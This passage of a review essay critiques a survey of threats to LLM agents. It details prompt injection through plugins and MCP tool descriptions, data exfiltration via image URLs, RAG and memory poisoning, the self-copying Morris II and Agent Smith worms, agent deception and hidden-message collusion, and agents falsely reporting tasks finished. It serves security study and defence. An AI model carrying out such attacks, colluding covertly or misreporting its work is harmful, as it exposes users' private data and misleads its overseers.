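Ji and colleagues measured how often agents put tasks in the wrong order. Their tool, PDoctor, writes requests such as "network diagnosis comes after network status check" and turns each into an inequality between positions in the plan. A solver confirms that some order satisfies all the inequalities. The agent then works with dummy tools that only record when it calls them, and a plan that violates any inequality counts as wrong.

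With three to five tasks per request, agents built on GPT-3.5 got 54% to 62% of plans wrong, compared with 22% to 36% for those built on GPT-4. Error rates rose with the number of tasks, but requests with more tasks were also longer and had more rules, so this isn't evidence of amplification either. The most common fix was swapping a few words for synonyms, which suggests that many of the failures had little to do with the logic of the task. These models date from late 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The method remains more useful than the rates because it checks what the agent did without relying on another model's judgment.

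One remedy in the survey is to prevent the model from choosing an invalid step. *Formal-LLM* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) has the developer write a grammar, a set of rules for which steps can be combined. Software keeps a list of what the plan still needs and offers the model only the options that the grammar allows. For example, if a user supplies a black-and-white photo and asks for the names of the objects in it, the software builds the plan backwards, from the object names to the photo.

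| Still needed | Options the software offers | The model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Text naming the objects | Any tool that produces text | An image classifier |
| An image for the classifier | An image editor, a tool that draws from text, or the original photo | A colouriser |
| An image for the colouriser | Any unused tool that produces an image, or the original photo | The original photo |

Nothing is missing now, so the agent can run the plan in reverse order, colouring the photo and then classifying it. The model never had the option of giving the classifier a paragraph of text. Li and colleagues allow each tool only once to prevent endless plans, but this can create dead ends. If other parts of a plan have already used every tool that extracts text from an image, the agent can't produce the text, and the software returns to the last step with an untried option.

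GPT-4 produced valid plans 53% of the time on its own, 76% when the prompt included worked examples, and 100% with Formal-LLM, which guarantees valid plans by design. A valid plan can still be a poor one, and on one group of text tasks GPT-4 scored higher with the worked examples (0.63) than with Formal-LLM's grammar (0.51). Someone also has to write the grammar, which is easy for image tools and much harder for open-ended requests.

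A grammar could also limit what an attacker can do, much as CaMeL does by fixing the plan before the assistant reads any email. If no rule allows forwarding to a new address, a hijacked model can't do it. But a grammar wouldn't stop the Thought-Attack, because calling the favoured translation tool is a valid step.

### Does a biased model belong in a security survey?

Faulty plans are one of several problems in the survey that need no attacker. Deng and colleagues also include training data with toxic or biased text, such as text that associates bankers with men, and models that tend to agree with whatever the user believes. They also describe an agent in a simulated kitchen that keeps trying to add cucumbers to a tomato salad when the kitchen has none. They classify all of these as misalignment. They discuss hallucination separately, with examples from medical summaries to computer games.

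A good argument for including them is that the same precautions often help against both accidents and attacks. Asking Ana before sending anything to a new recipient protects her whether the model made up the address or a criminal supplied it. Attackers can also exploit a model's ordinary mistakes, as with the invented package names.

The argument against rating defences for accidental faults and deliberate attacks on one scale is that an attacker changes how reliable an agent needs to be. A plan that fails once in a hundred runs is a nuisance if the failures are random, but the agent is useless if an outsider can find the request that causes the failure and send it every day. The survey even lists a deliberate attack under misalignment, in which researchers used 100 examples to remove ChatGPT's safety training, with a reported success rate of 88%.

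The argument against including these mistakes seems right about most of the bias material but wrong about hallucination. A sensible rule would be to include a model's mistake when it makes the agent use its access in a way the user didn't authorise, or when an outsider can cause it. Invented email addresses meet this rule, but the cucumber example doesn't. Neither does a stereotype about bankers, which is a serious problem but one that a security engineer has no special way to fix.

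### Testing tools that don't exist

Two of the survey's best examples come from ToolEmu, a system that Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023. In one, a user asks an agent to turn a pedestrian light green, and the agent does so while the cars also have a green light. In the other, a user wants to share confidential engineering notes with a colleague but forgets to give an email address. The agent makes one up from the colleague's name and gives that address access to the notes.

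ToolEmu tests for these failures by having a language model simulate the agent's tools. When the agent calls the traffic controller, the model generates a plausible reply and no real light changes. A second model then evaluates whether the agent did something dangerous. This lets developers test an agent with tools that would take weeks to build or be too risky to connect.

The first set of tests had 144 cases and 36 groups of tools. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the model acting as judge. Human reviewers agreed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen, so nearly a third were false alarms. Deng and colleagues correctly warn that the method depends heavily on the quality of the simulation. Their summary table is less careful, listing the ToolEmu paper twice under different names, once with a malicious user as the cause and once with malicious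 tools, although the person with the engineering notes was only forgetful.

ToolEmu is designed to find agents that exceed their authority. The other tool-related risk in the survey is that private data can leak on its way to or from a tool. The survey discusses PrivacyAsst, which addresses this risk with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. This took 1,100 times as much computation as an ordinary agent and still didn't fully hide people's identities.

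Deng and colleagues use that figure to argue that auditing tools strictly without slowing the agent down is hard. It's a poor example, because PrivacyAsst keeps the tool from reading the data, while auditing means recording and checking which tools an agent calls and what it sends them. Logging a call takes almost no time compared with running a language model. The hard part is deciding which calls are suspicious before the agent sends the email.

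The call for auditing is still one of the survey's better recommendations. The Thought-Attack would show up only in a log of tool calls, because the answer the user receives is correct. Deng and colleagues also want safety tests that cover a whole agent, and point out that ToolEmu and similar tests each examine only a part. AgentDojo partly does this for prompt injection, but it wouldn't detect other failures, such as an agent consistently buying the wrong shoes.

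### WebPilot was not malicious

The last single-agent threat the survey covers is the supply chain, the third-party tools that an agent's owner installs. Its main example of a bad tool is WebPilot, which it says was "designed as a malicious plugin for ChatGPT" to take over conversations and steal their history.

The source doesn't support this. *ChatGPT Plugins*, a 2023 post on the security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, describes an indirect prompt injection by a malicious website. Hidden instructions on the page made ChatGPT leak a summary of the conversation through the web address of an image, as EchoLeak later did with Copilot. WebPilot was an ordinary plugin that fetched web pages for ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* likewise describes it as a plugin for summarising pages, and Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT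 Plugin Exploit Explained* mentions it only as one way a victim might visit the attacker's site. The survey's table is closer to the source, since it lists a malicious user as the cause.

The mistake matters because Deng and colleagues recommend stricter supply-chain audits and letting agents call only trusted tools, and WebPilot would have passed those checks, since it worked as described. Rehberger also used a web page to make ChatGPT search for flights through the plugin of Expedia, a travel company that most audits would readily approve.

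Review of plugins was weak. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 could log in to another service on the user's behalf. OpenAI's rules required plugins to ask before taking an action, but apparently nobody enforced them. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* records that OpenAI did take down one plugin that Rehberger had shown to be exploitable. Rehberger reported the image trick in April 2023, and OpenAI replied that it was a feature. By that December, ChatGPT had begun checking whether an image was safe before loading it, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2023).

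Deng and colleagues found hardly any research on tools that are themselves malicious. This changed after Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools, in November 2024. Each tool comes with a plain-language description of what it does and how the model can call it. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a tool's author can hide instructions in this description. The model reads the whole description, but the user may see only the tool's short name.

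If Ana installs a currency converter with a poisoned description, that description could contain an instruction for her assistant to copy every outgoing email to a stranger. The converter doesn't have to run, because its description is in the prompt alongside those of her legitimate mail tools. Invariant Labs also warned that an author can change a description after the user has approved it, so checking a tool only at installation isn't enough.

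Trusted-tool policies make much more sense against this attack than against WebPilot, but they don't cover everything that can go wrong around a tool. In *BackdoorAgent*, triggers stayed active in the agent's work in 60% of the attacks that began at the tool stage. That figure doesn't measure lost money or documents, but it shows that hostile material from a tool often outlasts the step that brought it in.

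An attacker may need very little from an agent's tools, as a case from January 2026 shows. Willison describes an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant much like Ana's. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one message made the assistant send the attacker the contents of dozens of others, including legal and medical ones. As before, the assistant sent the data out in the address of an image. Superhuman's software allowed images only from approved sites, but the list included the Google address that also hosts Google Forms, and a form saves whatever data arrives in its web address. Superhuman quickly issued a fix.

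## Attacks through environments, other agents and memory

The attack on Superhuman AI was over once the assistant had read the message and sent the data. Hostile text can do more damage if an agent stores it and retrieves it later, or passes it to someone else's agent. Deng and colleagues cover these threats, and those from the environments in which agents run, in the second half of their survey.

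"AI Agents Under Threat" distinguishes four environments. In a simulated one, such as a virtual town of characters, somebody could use the agents to develop messages tailored to persuade particular people. In development and testing, a company that builds on another firm's model may inherit a backdoor. Where agents share computing resources, an attacker can give one agent such heavy tasks that the rest stall. In the physical environment, an attacker can send false signals to a robot's sensors. Much of the advice on these environments is ordinary computer security, such as keeping firmware up to date. The survey's most distinctive cases concern memory and other agents.

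### Planting lies in an agent's memory

Ana's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) when it adds entries from its long-term memory to the prompt. Chatbots also use RAG to answer from Wikipedia or a company's files. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker can do by adding texts to the store a RAG system retrieves from, without reading the store or accessing the model.

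The retriever gives every stored text T a score for its closeness to the question Q:

score(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g turn the question and the text into lists of numbers, and sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. The model receives the k texts with the highest scores. In the main tests, k was five.

A planted text must score high enough to be among those k texts, and once it is in the prompt it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These requirements can conflict, since a copy of the question would score very well but wouldn't answer anything. Zou and colleagues therefore put the target question in front of a short false passage written by GPT-4.

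They tested this on three public question sets, with stores of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. The table shows how often the model, Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| False passage only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| An order to give the false answer | 62% | 93% | 71% |
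| Question and false passage | 97% | 99% | 91% |

The question alone nearly always reached the model but rarely changed its answer. On HotpotQA, adding the question to the false passages did not help, because the passages were already similar enough to the questions to reach the model.

The third row matters for defence because false information worked better than an instruction, and an injection detector has little to find in text that contains no instructions. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help either. If five emails in Ana's mailbox state that the flour supplier has a new bank account, her assistant may accept this as true, as people do in ordinary invoice fraud.

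Deng and colleagues report that five poisoned samples among a million pieces of data can produce a 90% success rate. In the original study, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question. They attacked ten questions at a time, so the store held 50 planted texts, and repeated this until they had covered 100 questions.

This makes the attack narrower than it sounds in the survey. Five texts corrupt the answer to one question, not the whole database, and the attacker has to choose that question in advance. Controlling the answers to a thousand unrelated questions would take about 5,000 texts. However, the attacker doesn't need to guess a question's exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions before retrieval, the attack still succeeded between 79% and 93% of the time.

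The correction also explains why a large store offers so little protection. The planted texts compete only with the few genuine texts closest to the question, however many others the store holds. The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

The number of texts the retriever returns, k, matters more. With five planted texts and k set to five, almost everything the model received was false. The success rate fell when k was higher than five, because the extra texts were genuine. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues more generally that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. An attacker would therefore do best with obscure questions, such as a small supplier's account number, for which the store holds only one or two genuine texts.

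Zou and colleagues also tested the attack on an agent that could search the store repeatedly before answering. It succeeded between 52% and 72% of the time, less often than against the basic system. The agent wrote its own searches, which may have brought back fewer of the planted texts. Removing duplicates didn't stop the attack, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently, and a filter for odd-looking text couldn't separate the planted passages from genuine ones.

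The journal version of the survey cites *AgentPoison* (2024), by Zhaorun Chen and colleagues, which describes an attack where the attacker doesn't need to predict the user's question. The attacker computes a trigger, a short string of words that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the retriever's embedding space. The attacker's planted entries are in that region, so the agent retrieves them when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health records agent. The attacker still needs a way to get the trigger into the user's request.

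Both attacks assume that the attacker can write to the store, which is easy with a mailbox or a public website but seems harder with an agent's private notes. *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025) weakens this assumption. Its attacker is an ordinary user who asks carefully chosen questions until the agent saves a harmful record of the conversation. That record can mislead other users if they share the same memory.

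### Morris II, a message that copies itself

A planted text becomes a worm if it meets a third condition, that the agent sends a copy of it to another agent. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built such a message and called it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

Suppose an attacker emails Ana, and her assistant stores the message. It has no effect until her flour supplier writes to her and the assistant retrieves it, along with other related emails, to help draft a reply. The attacker's message contains a jailbreak and instructions to copy the whole message into the reply and add private details from the other retrieved emails. Ana's reply carries all this to the supplier, whose assistant stores it. The supplier's mailbox can then infect the next correspondent in the same way.

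Cohen and colleagues write the copying step as

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

where G is the model, x is the self-copying text, w and y are whatever surrounds it, and ‖ means that one text follows another. The payload is the result of the harmful order, here the private details. Since x comes out as well as going in, the next model receives it too.

The first version of their study, from March 2024, used 50 emails belonging to one of the researchers. Including more emails in the prompt made the worm more likely to be retrieved but less likely to be copied. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini Pro always copied the worm, but the retriever selected it only 5% to 10% of the time. With 35 to 50 emails, the retriever usually selected it, but the model copied it and leaked data at most 30% of the time. The worm spread fastest between these two ranges, at a rate of once every two to five emails.

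A later version used the mailboxes of 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. Cohen and colleagues found that when Gemini 1.5 Flash replied to an email or expanded the user's own text, with 20 emails in the prompt, about 20% of its drafts carried both the worm and private data. The rate was lower when it wrote a new email from only a subject line. At 20%, someone who sends ten emails with the assistant's help would infect two other mailboxes on average, if all the recipients use similar assistants.

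They also passed the worm along chains of 20 employees. Copying and leaking succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh mailbox, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. But they inserted the worm into every prompt instead of relying on the retriever, which would have failed to retrieve it at many steps. The test therefore measured only whether the text survived repeated copying.

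The damage was also limited in ways that the survey's summary omits. The stolen details went to the people the user was emailing, not to the attacker. Some details were wrong. When the researchers asked only for email addresses, 26% of those in the output were invented, even with just ten emails in the prompt. The copied text was visible in the draft, so a user who read it before sending would probably notice. The researchers had also built every assistant they tested. Deng and colleagues classify Morris II as a threat to agents that cooperate towards the same objectives, but these assistants had no shared objective. They belonged to people who happened to email each other, which is much more common.

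A worm has to copy itself, so a defender can look for the copy. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares each draft with the emails in the prompt and warns the user when they overlap too much. It caught every worm in the main test and raised a false alarm about once in 66 drafts. It did less well on a different set of emails, and they didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it. One obvious attack would be to add an instruction to paraphrase the worm at each step.

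### Have these worms escaped the laboratory?

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the Morris II email worm still worked on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which hostile instructions spread between coding assistants through repositories, the shared project folders that programmers copy from each other. Coding assistants are a worrying target because they can often run programs, while the email assistants in Morris II could only write text.

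All of these are demonstrations. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also studied worms that cross between agent platforms, but only in controlled environments, and the problems were reported to the platforms' maintainers. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* states that Morris II had not been seen in the wild, but the article is undated and covers only that worm. It has not been established whether any self-copying prompt has spread outside research.

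Reports of "AI worms" can also refer to programs that break into computers and use a language model to work out a new attack for each one. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) presents such a program, which the researchers ran in a closed virtual network. This kind of worm can spread to victims who don't use AI, so better email assistants would not stop it.

### Agent Smith and the arithmetic of infection

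Morris II depends on a model copying several sentences exactly. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by using an image, which agents can forward without reproducing it.

Each simulated agent ran on a model that handles both images and text, mostly LLaVA-1.5, and had an album of up to ten images. In every round, the software randomly divided the agents into pairs of one questioner and one answerer. The questioner chose an image from its album and sent it with a question about it to the answerer, which stored the image. The attacker made small, calculated changes to an image's pixels or border so that questioners would select it and both agents would produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance.

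Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean partner when asking a question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term is the rate of new infections. A pair of agents produces a new infection only if the questioner carries the harmful image and the answerer doesn't. This has probability c(1 − c), and there are half as many pairs as agents. The second term is the rate of recovery, which happens when newer images push the harmful one out of an agent's album.

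Take the worst case, where β = 1 and γ = 0. At first, half the carriers are questioners in any round and each infects one partner, so the number of carriers grows by half every round. If the attack starts with one agent out of N, the formula gives the time to reach a share c as

t = 2 [ln N + ln(c/(1 − c))]

For a million agents and a share of 90%, this is 2 × (13.8 + 2.2), or about 32 rounds. Counting in whole rounds gives 38, because in the smooth formula new carriers infect others before the round is over. A billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds.

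Recovery changes the result a great deal. These values of β and γ are illustrations and don't come from the experiments.

| β | γ | Rounds for one carrier to become 10% of a million | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 23 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 33 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 119 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Never | 0% |

The infection dies out whenever β ≤ 2γ. This gives defenders a clear target, but Gu and colleagues did not establish how to reach it in practice.

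Their experiments with smaller groups fit the theory well. With 256 agents and one initial carrier, 14% of agents produced the harmful sentence in round 8, 91% in round 16 and 99% in round 24. Those agents had short, similar conversations. The spread was somewhat slower when the conversations were more varied.

The paper's main result, stated in its title, is that a single image can jailbreak a million agents, and its opening illustration describes the attacker giving the image to one agent. To save computing time, the million-agent run began with the image in 1,024 albums, and almost all the agents were infected within 32 rounds. Nobody ran the million-agent experiment starting from one agent, but by the formula that would have added about 14 rounds (2 × ln 1,024), so the conclusion would still hold.

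The speed of the spread depends more on how the agents meet. Any agent could be paired with any other in each round, so the image wasn't confined to a small group. Real assistants mostly deal with the same few people and companies, so an infection would often reach agents that already had it. Every questioner also had to send an image, and the attacker could study the exact models beforehand to work out how to alter it. A population split evenly between two models was still vulnerable, but the attacker had designed the image for both. Even under these conditions, some attempts with smaller changes to the image's border failed because the agents stopped producing the harmful sentence, although the image kept spreading.

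### Deception and collusion

Agents can also harm each other without an outside attacker. Deng and colleagues describe one example, Hoodwinked, as a game in which agents search a locked room for a key and some use their persuasive skills to "induce others to commit suicide".

The survey misdescribes the game in Aidan O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023). In the original, the players are locked in a house and one of them is secretly the killer. After a killing, the survivors discuss it and vote to banish a suspect. The killer often denied the crime and accused somebody else, and this affected the vote. More advanced models were better killers in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because they argued more persuasively. O'Gara did find deception, but the game is weak evidence for the survey's suggestion that agents will turn on each other over scarce resources, because the rules gave one player a reason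 to lie.

Deng and colleagues also warn that agents could easily collude by hiding messages in their public communication, and imagine trading agents working together to drive out competitors. *Secret Collusion among Generative AI Agents* (2024), by some of the researchers behind an earlier study the survey cites, found that most models of the time had limited ability to hide messages, although GPT-4 was clearly better at it. "Easily" was too strong in 2024, but GPT-4's improvement over earlier models supports the warning.

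### Which remedies would help?

Deng and colleagues say that the usual protections for cooperating agents, such as majority votes, "remain rudimentary" and may make the whole system exponentially less efficient. They give no measurements of the lost efficiency.

"AI Agents Under Threat" proposes rules for what agents may send each other, and permissions for each agent that can change with the circumstances. In one of its examples, an agent passes a user's personal information to another agent that only has to look up the weather. The survey also calls for better tests and retrieval methods for memory, and for policies on transparency, accountability and privacy for companies that deploy agents.

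In the infection model, a useful measure has to lower β or raise γ. Limiting what agents can forward lowers β, and this is probably the best of the proposals because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. Deleting old memories raises γ, but the gain can be modest even when agents forget almost everything. When Gu and colleagues cut the albums from ten images to two, the time until 90% of agents were infected at once rose from about 18 rounds to 23.

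Cohen and colleagues discuss storing emails only from known senders, but this has a similar weakness. It would block the attacker's first message to Ana, but not later copies, which come from real correspondents. A deployment policy that makes Ana read each draft before it goes out would stop the visible version of Morris II, but the assistant would save her less time.

Most of this is still untested on agents with real accounts, as most attack studies use a single agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is an exception. For two weeks, twenty researchers, sometimes acting as normal users and sometimes as attackers, interacted with agents that had lasting memory, email, a chat server and the ability to run commands. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information, used up computing resources and passed unsafe practices to each other.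 The cases show that failures from several of the survey's categories can occur in one small deployment, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use. In some cases the agents also reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't, so an owner who relied on their reports would not have known about the failure.
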